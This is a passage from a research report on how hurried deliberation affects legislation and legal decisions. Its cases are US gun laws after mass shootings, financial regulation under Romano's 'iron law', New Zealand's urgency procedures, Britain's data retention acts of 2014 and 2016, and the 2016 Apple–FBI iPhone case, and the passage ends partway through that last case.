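Republican-controlled legislatures passed 120% more laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, which reports on the final version of the study, published in a journal in 2020. (The 2019 draft has 115%.) Democratic-controlled legislatures did not significantly change the number of laws they passed tightening or loosening gun restrictions. Luca and colleagues did find more laws tightening restrictions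 after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result is based on only eleven cases.

The figures for looser and tighter laws cover only 37% of the laws studied. Eight people who didn't know what the study was about read summaries of the laws, two to each summary, and the two readers agreed 52% of the time. Luca and his co-authors kept the laws that both readers had marked as tighter or both as looser. When the readers agreed, their answers nearly always matched the researchers' own coding, so the direction of the finding is probably right, but its size is less certain.

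These numbers show that alarm does not always help safety advocates. Luca and his co-authors suggest that Republican legislators had more to gain from acting when guns suddenly drew public attention, because gun owners were better organized and Republicans, unlike Democrats with gun control, had made gun rights part of their identity. Some Republican legislators also sincerely believed that armed teachers would make schools safer. Public opinion helped supporters of gun control less than one might expect. Frey and Kirk's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions* used surveys from 1987 to 2018 and found that shootings raised support for stricter permits only among Democrats, except after school shootings, which shifted opinion in both parties.

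Individual legislators seem to change their minds very little. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) estimated the positions of 1,864 legislators in six states from their votes on gun bills over twelve years. On average, a shooting in or near a legislator's district did not change the legislator's position. But in interviews, several California legislators who had experienced such a shooting said it had changed what they did. One Republican complained that Democrats had used the deaths as a "Trojan horse" for laws they already wanted.

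Both results can be true. Chen and Kappelman compared legislators near a shooting with other legislators, so their method would miss a change that affected a whole legislature at once. A shooting could change which bills reach a vote without changing how anyone votes. In that case, the party that controls the agenda and has a bill ready would benefit.

After 2014, supporters of stricter gun laws caught up. The 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School had led to the creation of Everytown for Gun Safety, a well-funded group that helped elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia, which then passed universal background checks. In 2020, according to UCLA Anderson Review, states passed 42 laws tightening gun rules and 14 loosening them. Unlike the earlier estimate, this count is not causal, but it is consistent with Birkland's finding that disasters help groups that organized beforehand, which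 in this case took years.

Legislatures usually have to wait for their next session to act, so the study measures the effects of alarm over about a year, not days.

### Ready-made financial laws and the fight over details

The best-known theory of what happens when legislators hurry is the "iron law of financial regulation," proposed by Roberta Romano of Yale Law School. Her *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* describes a sequence that begins with a crash. Voters and journalists demand action, and legislators who want to be reelected can't argue for waiting until someone understands what went wrong. Congress therefore adopts proposals that people have been promoting for years, often as answers to other problems, and leaves agencies to settle what it can't settle in time. The law then stays in force because the American system gives opponents of repeal so many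 places to block it.

Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. It required independent audit committees and restricted the services that auditors could sell to their clients. Reformers had wanted both for some time, and Romano thinks the research available to Congress gave little support to either. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009. It runs to 848 pages, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933, and called for federal agencies to write about 400 sets of rules. Romano suspects that delegating on this scale lets legislators take credit for acting and blame an agency if things go badly.

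Sarbanes-Oxley weakens the view that short windows favor incumbents, because its ready-made proposals came from reformers and firms paid for them. Incumbents did better in the rulemaking that followed Dodd-Frank. Romano (2014) reports in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that four years after the law passed, agencies had finished 52% of the rules and missed 45% of the deadlines. She attributes much of the delay to lobbying by the firms the rules would affect. In 2011, for instance, regulators proposed that lenders should have to keep part of the risk on mortgages they packaged and sold, unless the borrower had put down at least 20% and met other conditions. The housing industry, legislators and consumer groups objected, and the final rule of 2014 dropped the down payment condition. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, although here the industry had outside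 allies.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes this account of how financial laws arise, based on seven American statutes from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief law of 2020. Crises prompted some of them, but a close election and a bank merger prompted others. Ready-made ideas rarely became law without substantial change, because their sponsors had to bargain for votes with shifting groups of allies. On this view, the laws are experiments by a working legislature, and there is less reason to distrust them.

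The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Congress usually had months to consider these laws, which gave sponsors time to change the text. Dodd-Frank passed about twenty-two months after the worst weeks of the crisis, so it is rather weak evidence about haste. Seven laws are also too few to show what usually happens, and readers could disagree about how much change counts as substantial. The idea that ready-made text passes nearly unchanged is most plausible for windows much shorter than any Romano studied.

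Laer's dissertation *Patterns of Lawmaking* (2017) covers 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades. In crises, laws passed faster and grew longer. Laer calls the longer ones "Christmas tree laws" because legislators hang their own projects on a bill that is bound to pass. Laer argues that interest groups mostly react to these bills. Lobbyists need time to find the relevant clause, work out its effect and reach the right legislator, and in a crisis they have less time and more clauses to check. Certain coalitions still secure favors, but the officials who draft, interpret and carry out the laws do better, since legislators and officials both have reasons to delegate.

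Laer measured the speed and length of laws. His account of interest groups is mainly a theory that would explain the pattern. If he is right, a short window helps the executive more than it helps most companies, except those already involved in the discussions.

### Does haste make bad law?

Romano proposes adding sunset clauses to financial laws passed in a hurry, so that they expire after five or six years unless Congress votes to keep them. By then legislators would know what had caused the crisis and what the law had done, and opponents of repeal could no longer win just by blocking a vote. She also thinks firms would lobby less fiercely over the first version if they were sure of a second chance to change it.

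The law professor John Coffee objects that financial firms would capture the review because the public, unlike the industry, would have lost interest by then. He also doubts that the flaws in crisis laws last, and points out that Romano, who criticizes Congress for acting without evidence, has little evidence for her own remedy. Romano responds by citing the experience of American states. In the late 1970s, thirty-five legislatures passed sunset laws covering state agencies. Scholars who studied the reviews judged them mostly successful, although no major agency closed and many states later tired of the cost.

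Coffee's objection seems the stronger one where a law restrains an industry. Where a law gives powers to the government, an agency would be defending powers it already uses, and it could argue that removing them would be dangerous. Britain put a sunset clause in its hurried surveillance law of 2014, so the two possibilities can be compared.

Other reformers would rather question a law before it passes. In 2009 the Constitution Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's Parliament, proposed that a minister who wants to fast-track a bill should have to explain why speed is necessary for every part of it. The minister would also have to say whether existing law could deal with the problem, whether outside groups and the relevant committees have had a chance to comment, and whether the bill has a sunset clause and, if not, why not. The question about every part of the bill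 is the most useful, because it is aimed at old proposals added to an urgent bill. But a government with a majority can still pass the bill after giving poor answers.

McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee (2012), in *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives*, built on the Lords' list to assess a parliament with few obstacles to speed. New Zealand has a single chamber, which can pass an urgency motion by simple majority. The House then sits for longer hours and drops the usual gaps between stages, so a bill can become law in one sitting. The most drastic form of urgency skips the select committee, a small group of members that normally spends up to six months on a bill and takes public comments.

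Between 1987 and 2010, 88 bills skipped the committee. McLeay and her co-authors looked for reasons why 55 of them did so after the electoral reform of 1996. They used a lenient standard, accepting an unexpected court ruling, an outside deadline, a need to prevent speculation, or the lack of any objection in the House. Nineteen bills met this standard, and another nine were tax measures, which parliaments traditionally hurry. The researchers found no reason for the other 27, which were also more often opposed. Only four of the 27 passed their final reading unopposed, compared with eight of the 19.

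A film industry law of October 2010 was among the 27. Warner Bros. had been considering whether to move the filming of *The Hobbit* out of New Zealand after a dispute with an actors' union. The government reached a deal with the studio, then rushed through a law that made film workers contractors unless their agreements said otherwise. Labour and the Greens opposed it. The studio's threat created the time pressure, but the researchers evidently did not count it as an outside deadline. This is a single case, and the studio was seeking lighter obligations as an employer, not trying to hinder its rivals. Still, it is the clearest example in this research of a business gaining from a deliberation window of only days.

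Governments used urgency much less when they had to bargain for votes. The share of bills given urgency at some stage fell from 72% in the parliament of 1987–1990, when one party had a majority, to 28% in 2005–2008, when a minority government depended on smaller parties. The fall was uneven, and the share rose again to 36% after 2008. Participants and observers interviewed for the study said the main reason for urgency was a shortage of parliamentary time. New governments were also impatient, and some claimed that winning an election entitled them to skip the usual scrutiny.

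McLeay and colleagues interviewed people who named hurried bills that had turned out badly and that Parliament later had to amend. But the researchers did not compare hurried and ordinary bills systematically, and they say they can't tell whether urgency usually harms the quality of a law. They object to urgency mainly because citizens lose their chance to comment, which would be a loss even if every hurried law turned out well.

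Hurried procedures can also become a habit, with the executive expecting to legislate quickly even after a crisis eases. *Post-crisis Emergency Legislation Consolidation* (Staronova, Lacková and Sloboda, 2023) examines Slovakia before, during and after the first phase of the pandemic, from 2019 to 2021. The country had a good reputation for consulting the public and assessing the effects of new laws. The paper distinguishes emergency procedures, which adapt the rules on consultation and assessment to a crisis, from non-standard ones, which break them. Both kinds continued after the crisis had eased, without proper justification from the government. People whom the government would normally have consulted had less chance to learn about a bill or argue over it.

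### Telling haste from severity

Governments hurry most when they are most frightened, so comparing crisis laws with ordinary ones can't isolate the effect of haste. A law passed in a crisis may be harsh because legislators had no time or because the danger was severe, and it may be badly written because nobody yet understood the problem.

In *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, a 2025 draft, Romano finds that crisis laws often skip hearings and reach the House under rules that let the majority's leaders block amendments, while ordinary financial laws usually come up under open rules or by agreement. But the crisis laws also came from more liberal Congresses with larger and more united majorities, and from periods of heavy press coverage of banking. This makes the effects of haste hard to separate from those of political conditions, since those majorities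 might have passed much the same laws with a year of hearings.

Romano's account of the Basel accords is the best evidence that slower deliberation does not always prevent bad rules. The accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, and regulators negotiate them over years with little public attention. The first took most of the 1980s and the second took six years. Romano argues that both encouraged banks around the world to invest heavily in mortgage securities and government bonds, which made the financial crisis of 2007–2009 worse. If she is right, some of the errors that people blame on haste probably come from the difficulty of the subject.

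Other comparisons get closer to separating haste from danger, though each has its own weakness.

| Comparison | What it can isolate | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Similar disasters in countries with different emergency powers | The effect of the powers, for a given number of people affected | Powers and the kind of government that holds them; it doesn't measure speed |
| States with and without a mass shooting in the same year | The effect of a shocking event | Attention, grief and party politics; every legislature had months |
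| Bills that a government hurries without any emergency | Haste with no danger behind it | Haste and controversy, since governments choose which bills to hurry |
| A hurried law and the vote on renewing it | The value of more time for the same measure | Time and hindsight, and by then the law is the status quo |

Hurried bills with no emergency behind them are the most promising of these, and they are common. In the United States, the debt limit is one source. Congress sets itself a date on which something bad will happen unless it acts, then waits until the date is near. *Legislating crisis* (Kamin, 2017) describes years in which Congress went from one such deadline to the next, damaging the economy and federal agencies. The time pressure came from Congress's own choices, not from an outside enemy or accident. These deadlines are unusual in that everybody sees them coming and can prepare.

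The legislative calendar might allow a better test. Some American legislatures meet for only part of the year, and some don't hold a regular session every year. Legislators can act within weeks of a shooting that happens during a session, but they may have most of a year if it happens a month after they go home. Because shootings aren't timed to the legislative calendar, the difference between the resulting laws would come closer to the effect of time alone. The difficulty is that there are few cases to compare. Luca and colleagues had only 169 mass shootings to work with, and few of those led to a law within weeks.

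## Britain's data retention laws of 2014 and 2016

Britain legislated twice on data retention, first in a rush and then at length, which provides something close to the comparison that most studies of hurried laws lack. Both laws let the government order phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications so that police and intelligence agencies can ask for them later. These records, known as communications data, show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Theresa May was home secretary when Parliament passed the first law in July 2014 and prime minister when it passed the second in November 2016.

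The dispute began with the European Union's Data Retention Directive of 2006, which required member states to make companies keep communications records. Britain implemented it through regulations, which ministers draft and Parliament can't normally amend. On 8 April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid because it lacked adequate limits. The ruling left the British regulations in place but removed the EU law they were based on. That mattered because data protection law requires companies to delete records they no longer need for business unless another law requires otherwise.

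### Ninety-three days in private, seven in public

May announced emergency legislation on Thursday 10 July, 93 days after the ruling. In her statement to the House of Commons, *Communications data and interception*, she said the bill had to become law before Parliament's summer recess, or the police might lose access to the data "overnight". She also wanted to remove some foreign companies' doubts about whether Britain's main surveillance law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, applied to them.

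Parliament received the bill on Monday 14 July. The Home Office's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 Explanatory Notes* (2014) list all remaining Commons stages on the 15th, the main Lords debate on the 16th, and the remaining Lords stages and Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, on the 17th. The deliberation window was 100 days, counted from the ruling to the first binding decision, but people outside the government and the talks between the three largest parties had only the last seven days.

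In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill (Business of the House)* (2014), the security minister, James Brokenshire, attributed the delay to the time the government needed to clarify a complex ruling and consider what companies were telling it. David Davis, a Conservative MP who opposed the bill, said he understood that the Conservatives and their coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, had spent the three months arguing. He complained that the Commons now had one day to decide what the two parties could not. The Liberal Democrat Julian Huppert confirmed a disagreement over how far any new law should go. Davis added that ministers should have expected the ruling, since courts in Germany and Romania had already rejected data retention.

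Ministers chose the recess as their deadline. Huppert asked what would definitely go wrong if Parliament passed the bill in September, and Brokenshire cited only the risks that companies would stop cooperating and that somebody might sue. The government also insisted that the old regulations were still fully in force, which is hard to reconcile with the prospect of losing the data overnight. Another Liberal Democrat, Duncan Hames, suggested using the following week, when the Commons had only an end-of-term debate planned.

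The legal risk was probably real, which gave the government a good reason to act soon but a much weaker one for acting in four days. Huppert, who was proud of having helped to stop an earlier surveillance bill, said companies had told him there was a problem. The Green MP Caroline Lucas, who called the emergency "totally manufactured", also pointed out that a legal challenge to the regulations was under way that week.

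### What MPs could change

After Labour's leaders agreed to support the bill, MPs voted 436 to 49 for the one-day timetable, which allowed about nine hours of debate. Tom Watson, a Labour opponent of the bill, said members had been given 47 minutes the day before to submit amendments in the usual way, although the Speaker accepted late ones. Members had to write their amendments before hearing the government's case.

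They changed the bill, but not the retention power. Labour's front bench proposed no amendments to the clause that created it (Hansard, 2014). The government accepted Labour's demand for a report every six months from the commissioner who oversaw interception. It also turned a promised inquiry into a legal duty, requiring David Anderson, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, to examine all investigatory powers by May 2015. *A Question of Trust* (Anderson, 2015) describes this review as part of the deal that secured cross-party support. May had also said the government would create a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board, but that promise was not written into the bill, and the government never created the board.

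The most important vote was on how long the law should last. Watson proposed that it expire at the end of 2014, which would have forced a full debate within months. Brokenshire replied that Parliament would then have to decide before Anderson had reported. MPs rejected the amendment by 454 votes to 56 and kept the government's date, 31 December 2016.

The Lords Constitution Committee, which has had a set of questions for hurried bills since 2009, reported on 16 July. According to UK Parliament's *Handling of Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014), the committee accepted that the ruling called for urgent legislation but thought the clauses on foreign companies were unrelated to the ruling. It also warned of "suspicions that are naturally aroused when legislation is fast-tracked", as quoted in Statewatch's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill (DRIP)*.

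Ministers said throughout that they were creating no new powers. For data retention this was mostly true. The home secretary could demand only the kinds of record listed in the old regulations, had to consider each demand necessary and proportionate, and could set a period shorter than the previous fixed 12 months. The claim is harder to accept for foreign companies. The former home secretary Jack Straw argued that the 2000 law had always been meant to reach them, but the Home Office acknowledged that some of the largest providers questioned this and would comply only with a clear legal obligation. Even if Straw was right, the new clause strengthened the government's position by settling the dispute.

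Still, the executive did not use the rush to obtain the broader retention powers it most wanted. In 2012 May had published a draft Communications Data Bill that would have required companies to keep much more data, but the Liberal Democrats vetoed it. She told the Commons in July 2014 that she still believed in the bill but that the coalition did not agree. Passing a law in four days required all three large parties to agree beforehand, which ruled out anything one of them had already refused.

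### What the expiry date did

Liberal Democrats presented the expiry date as their main achievement. One argued, in press coverage collected in David Davis MP's *David Davis comments across the papers on the Government's emergency legislation*, that a law which would "automatically delete itself" forced a rethink of the entire system. The expiry date did force ministers to legislate again, but Parliament extended the power before then. The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 added data that help to show who was using a given internet address, and the Lords committee, as UK Parliament reported, objected that a partly fast-tracked bill was amending a fast-tracked law. The UK Parliament's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014* (2014), in the version in force from April 2015, exempted companies providing internet access from keeping data that would identify the services a customer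 had connected to.

By the time the second law was due, letting the power lapse was hardly an option. Police were using the records every day, and even the MPs who took the first law to court asked the judges not to end the whole scheme at once. The expiry date gave opponents another debate, but the government entered it defending an existing capability. This was one of the two possibilities raised in the argument over sunset clauses for financial laws.

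### The slower law

Three reviews published in 2015 reached different conclusions about who should approve warrants to read or listen to someone's communications. Until then, ministers had always approved them alone. In March, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in *Privacy and Security* (2015), wanted ministers to keep this power. In June, Anderson recommended giving it to judges. In July, the Independent Surveillance Review, run by the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank, proposed that in national security cases a minister should sign the warrant and a judicial commissioner should then review the decision before the warrant took effect.

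The Conservatives had won a majority in May 2015 and no longer needed the Liberal Democrats. On 4 November they published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill, which adopted the requirement that both a minister and a judge approve warrants. They called this the double lock. Three parliamentary committees examined the draft. The main one, the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016), had members from both Houses, including a Liberal Democrat and a Scottish Nationalist. It made 86 recommendations in its report of 11 February 2016. It supported the double lock, asked the government to publish a fuller justification for collecting data in bulk, and wanted judges to check urgent warrants sooner. The Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the draft seemed to have suffered from too little time and preparation.

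The government introduced a revised bill on 1 March, less than three weeks after the joint committee's report, partly because of the deadline in the 2014 law. But the additional months produced changes that nobody could have drafted in July 2014. The Independent Surveillance Review proposed letting a minister's urgent warrant run for up to fourteen days before a judge finished reviewing it. The draft bill cut this to five working days, and the final Act to three. Ministers also published a case for the bulk powers, and after Labour pressed them to have it tested, Anderson spent the summer examining it. The Investigatory Powers Act received Royal Assent on 29 November 2016, almost thirteen months after the draft.

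| Subject | 2014 Act | 2016 Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Interception warrants | A minister approves them alone | A minister approves them, then a judicial commissioner |
| Orders to companies to retain data | The home secretary issues them | The home secretary issues them, after a judicial commissioner approves |
| Police access to retained records | A senior officer in the same organization approves it | Mostly the same, with a judicial commissioner for requests meant to identify journalists' sources |
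| Records of the websites and services people connect to | Not included | Companies may have to keep them for up to 12 months |
| Bulk collection and hacking by the intelligence agencies | Not covered; the agencies relied on older, vaguer laws | Set out openly, with warrants under the double lock |
| Expiry | 31 December 2016 | None; a ministerial report after about five years |

The double lock is weaker than it sounds, because the judicial commissioner reviews the minister's reasons for a warrant but does not decide afresh whether it is justified. It was still a substantial change to a system in which no judge had been involved.

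The power to make companies keep connection records was the clearest expansion. It had helped cause the fight over the 2012 draft, and Anderson had said in 2015 that nobody had shown him a strong enough case for it. May got the power after a year of scrutiny, though she had failed to get it under the coalition, which passed the 2014 law in four days. This is the opposite of what the claim about the executive predicts. The longer process did lead ministers to drop a plan to make British companies keep records of foreign services' traffic over their networks, which Anderson had also questioned.

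Parliament repealed the retention sections of the 2014 law on 30 December 2016, one day before they would have expired.

### Both laws lost in court

Davis and Watson challenged the 2014 Act with the help of the civil liberties group Liberty. The High Court ruled for them on 17 July 2015, exactly a year after the Act became law. In its order, the High Court (2015) faulted the Act for not restricting the use of retained data to serious crime and for not requiring a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.

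The judges suspended their order until after 31 March 2016 to give Parliament time to fix the law. They observed that "legislation enacted in haste is more prone to error" and called for thorough scrutiny in both Houses (*Davis & Ors v SSHD*, 2015). The government appealed. That autumn the Court of Appeal provisionally favoured the government's view that the EU ruling had not set binding requirements for national laws, according to Monckton Chambers' *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015). It referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

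The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 21 December 2016, ten days before the 2014 Act was due to expire. The court's *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016) explained that EU law did not allow general and indiscriminate retention, though states could require targeted retention to fight serious crime. In January 2018, more than a year after the Act had expired, the Court of Appeal declared that it had been unlawful on both of the points the High Court had identified. The Act had by then applied to the successful challengers for its full term.

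The 2016 Act had both of these defects too, despite what the High Court's remark about haste would suggest. During the committee stage, Liberty had asked MPs to require a judge's approval for access to communications data, but Parliament left the decision largely to the police and other agencies. On the day of the EU ruling, SCL's *CJEU Ruling in Data Retention Cases* (2016) noted that relevant parts of the new Act might also be incompatible with EU law. In April 2018 the High Court found the Act incompatible for the same two reasons, which the government had by then conceded, and gave ministers until 1 November to amend it. The court rejected Liberty's broader argument that the Act allowed indiscriminate retention.

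Regulations made on 31 October 2018 allowed police to obtain the more revealing records only for serious crime and created an independent office to approve requests. In June 2022 the High Court ruled against part of the Act again, because it let the intelligence agencies obtain retained data for ordinary criminal investigations without independent approval. But much of Liberty's challenge failed, including its claim that the bulk powers breached human rights law, which the High Court rejected in 2019.

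More time did not prevent the error over access, even though it had been noticed. The joint committee that spent several months examining the 2012 draft was satisfied with approval inside the police, as Brokenshire reminded MPs in 2014. The High Court ruled in July 2015 that this was unlawful, but ministers were appealing and wrote the next law as if they might win.

| Fact | 2014 Act | 2016 Act |
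|---|---|---|
| Trigger | EU court ruling of 8 April 2014 | The first law's expiry date, 31 December 2016 |
| Clock-setter | The government, which chose the summer recess as the deadline; behind it, an uncertain legal risk | The expiry date, which the government had chosen and Parliament had approved |
| Days available | 100 from the ruling; seven from the announcement; four in Parliament | 391 from the draft bill to Royal Assent |
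| Objections heard before or after the act | Briefly before; mostly after, in the reviews and in court | Mostly before, but the argument over access continued in court |
| Who had gained when the window closed | The executive, which kept retention and secured its reach over foreign companies; campaigners won a review and an expiry date | The executive, which gained connection records and a secure legal basis for bulk powers; campaigners won the double lock |
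| What survived later review | Courts found two defects, but the power stayed in use until the Act ended | Almost everything, after ministers changed the rules on access in 2018 |

### Time or Snowden?

The double lock may owe little to the extra time. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began leaking documents about mass surveillance by the agency and its British partner, GCHQ. The leaks changed the politics of surveillance. Rosemont (2014), in *On Emergency U.K. Data Retention Legislation*, linked the dispute over the 2014 Act to the leaks within days of its passage. Two of the three reviews that shaped the 2016 Act had begun before the 2014 bill existed. American companies, embarrassed by the leaks, had become much warier of British requests. Anderson took evidence from several of them and thought judicial warrants would improve public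 confidence.

But the 2014 Act also came after Snowden, by thirteen months, and it did not require judicial approval. Public alarm alone had led to a review and some reports. Longer scrutiny alone had not led to judicial approval either. The 2012 draft bill was examined for months before Snowden's disclosures, and it died without leading to any new safeguard on warrants. The committee that examined it said that Parliament should not grant powers on a merely precautionary basis, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint Committee on the Draft Communications Data Bill*. The original retention regulations had neither public alarm nor long scrutiny. Huppert told the Commons that they had received no debate in the chamber and 62 minutes in committee.

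Of these four measures, only the one with both a long process and a worried public ended with judges approving warrants. This suggests that the disclosures created demand for a safeguard and the slower timetable gave people a chance to design one. The comparison can't support much more than that because it has only one measure in each category, and the High Court's ruling of July 2015 also put pressure on ministers to involve somebody independent.

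Neither the length of deliberation nor Snowden's disclosures explain why the power grew. A review required by the 2016 Act, about five years after it came into force, led to another law, passed in April 2024. In Hansard's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL]*, ministers described it as making targeted changes, not creating new powers. It loosened the rules on some bulk datasets and gave the agencies a new way to search connection records. The 2012 process was the only long one that substantially reduced what the home secretary was asking for, and in that case a party in the government, the Liberal Democrats, was willing to use its veto. The party had 57 MPs after the 2010 election and eight after the 2015 election.

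## Apple and the FBI in 2016

In the dispute over a terrorist's iPhone, the U.S. Justice Department needed one judge's signature and got it the day it asked, whereas British ministers had needed the support of three parties to rush a surveillance law through Parliament.

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people at a county office gathering in San Bernardino, California, and died the same day in a shoot-out with police. The next day FBI agents found an iPhone 5c that Farook's employer, the county public health department, had issued to him. They had a warrant, and the county consented to the search, but they didn't know the passcode. Apple's operating system, iOS, slows repeated guesses, and users can set it to make the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong ones.

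The FBI had held the phone for 75 days when prosecutors went to court on 16 February 2016. They applied without Apple present, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California signed the order they had drafted. *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to disable the erase function, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically, and remove the delays between them, so that a computer could try every combination. The order suggested that Apple write a special version of its software that would run only on Farook's phone. The FBI couldn't write this software itself because iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely, and could name a reasonable cost.

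Apple had five business days, until about 23 February, to tell the court that the work would be unreasonably burdensome. It said publicly that it would fight. On 19 February, prosecutors filed a motion to compel Apple to obey, citing the urgency of the investigation. That same day, Pym discussed dates with both sides by telephone and replaced the deadline with a longer timetable. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2016) gave Apple until 26 February to file its objections and outside groups until 3 March to file supporting briefs, and set a hearing for 22 March.

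Counted strictly, the deliberation window was less than a day, since the application and the order have the same date. In practice, the order never bound Apple. Pym said on 21 March that the order had effectively been on hold while the parties exchanged briefs, and that Apple had not been flouting it (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Reporter's Transcript of Oral Proceedings*, 2016).

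### A law from 1789

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", meaning formal written orders, so long as these fit established legal principles. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a line. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was, and whether the investigators needed its help. Apple and the FBI argued over these three points in 2016.

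The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) argued that Apple was connected to the case because it had written the phone's software, still controlled it, and had designed it in a way that blocked a lawful search. Apple (2016) answered that it neither owned nor held the phone and had no existing way to read the data. It argued that if selling a phone and updating its software were enough to connect a company to a case, any manufacturer would be permanently tied to whatever its customers did.

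Prosecutors argued that the order put little burden on Apple, since writing code was its ordinary business and it could destroy the program afterwards. Apple estimated in its motion, which Techdirt quotes, that the work would take six to ten engineers and other employees, and it later spoke of several weeks of coding. That is a small burden for a company of Apple's size, and its stronger argument was that the program would be used repeatedly. Once the program existed, Apple's engineers could adapt it to another phone of the same model within minutes. ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order* quotes Apple's statement in the motion that state and local officials had already announced that they wanted to open hundreds of other phones in cases unrelated to terrorism. Repeated use would also make theft of the program more likely. Prosecutors replied that a court should count only the direct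 burden of obeying this order.

The third point, necessity, mattered most. The U.S. government (2016) told Pym that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help it finish the search. According to the motion to compel, technicians from Apple and the FBI had agreed that none of four alternatives would work. One was to have the phone back itself up to Apple's servers, where investigators could have read the data. But the county had reset the account password within hours of the attack, which made a new backup impossible. The FBI later admitted that it had told the county to reset it. Apple said the government hadn't shown that it had asked other agencies, such as the National Security Agency, for help.

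The two sides also disagreed about whether Congress had already settled the question. A 1994 law requires telephone carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. Prosecutors said it covered calls in progress but not data stored on a phone, so the All Writs Act could fill the gap. Apple said Congress had debated a wider duty to help and declined to create one. Its lawyers cited the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, another case where the executive claimed a power that Congress had refused to grant. They also argued that forcing engineers to write and sign code would violate the company's freedom of speech.

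The search itself raised unusually few privacy concerns, because the phone's user was a dead mass murderer and its owner had agreed to the search. Apple's best arguments were about everyone else's phones, and Pym had no clear guidance from the Act or the 1977 ruling on how much weight to give them.

Some in the administration were also looking for a case like this. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote to colleagues that the mood in Congress was hostile to a law on encryption but "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack". He saw value in keeping options open for that moment, which amounts to waiting for a policy window. The email, which Apple quoted to the court from press reports, doesn't show that the FBI chose the San Bernardino case for that reason. The executive was also divided. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said publicly in March 2016 that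 he did not believe in back doors, which are deliberate weaknesses that let investigators in.

### What the extra weeks allowed

Apple filed its motion to cancel the order on 25 February, a day before the deadline. By then it was objecting to the speed of the process as well as its legal basis. In the motion, quoted in Fortune (2016), Apple accused the government of giving up on legislation, then invoking terrorism and going to court behind closed doors to "cut off debate". Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wanted Congress to settle the question.

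The longer timetable gave many people time to file briefs that the original five days would have ruled out. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *In re Search of an Apple iPhone* lists briefs from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, civil liberties groups, law professors and cryptographers. Relatives of the victims filed a brief supporting the government, as did police and prosecutors' associations. The California State Sheriffs' Association's *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2016) objected to Apple's setting its customers' privacy against the needs of an investigation. Pym never ruled, so it is unknown whether any of these briefs would have changed her mind.

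The House Judiciary Committee's hearing on 1 March had a more visible effect, because Apple could use the testimony in court. Two weeks later, Apple told Pym that the FBI's director, James Comey, had conceded that he would "of course" return to court to make companies unlock other phones, which undercut the claim that the case concerned one device. Comey had also called the password reset a mistake, while prosecutors were defending it as a reasoned decision. Apple chose these quotations to help its case, but it also quoted Comey's statement that he did not question Apple's motives.

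A day before the hearing, a federal magistrate in New York had refused the government a similar order. Prosecutors there had applied on 8 October 2015 for help with a phone belonging to a suspect in a methamphetamine case. Unlike Pym, who later signed at once, Judge James Orenstein heard from Apple before deciding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, he asked Apple for its views the day after the application, heard both sides on 26 October, and ruled on 29 February 2016, 144 days after the application, that the Act did not authorize the order.

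The two cases offer a rare comparison because judges in the same court system handled nearly the same request at different speeds. The comparison suggests that hearing the company first made a difference, but the cases differed in other ways. A drug case creates less pressure than a terrorist attack, and Orenstein had doubts from the start, raising the question of his authority without being asked. On the other hand, the government should have had the easier case in New York, because the phone ran older software that Apple could already open, which made the burden on the company lighter. Orenstein's slower process was also narrower. He turned away a brief from the American Civil Liberties Union because he thought the government and Apple could cover the legal question themselves.

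Before October 2015, Apple had complied with a significant number of court orders to help search older phones, and prosecutors told Judge Sheri Pym that it had not disputed any of them. Prosecutors wrote the orders and judges signed them without hearing an opposing argument, which fits the Paris School's point that powers build up through routine. By the time the San Bernardino case made headlines, the government could cite years of compliance as evidence that its request was normal.

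### Had the FBI run out of options?

On 21 March, the day before the hearing, prosecutors asked to postpone it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Government's Ex Parte Application for a Continuance* (2016) reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone on 20 March. Pym canceled the hearing and suspended her order. On 28 March the government told her that it had the data and no longer needed Apple.

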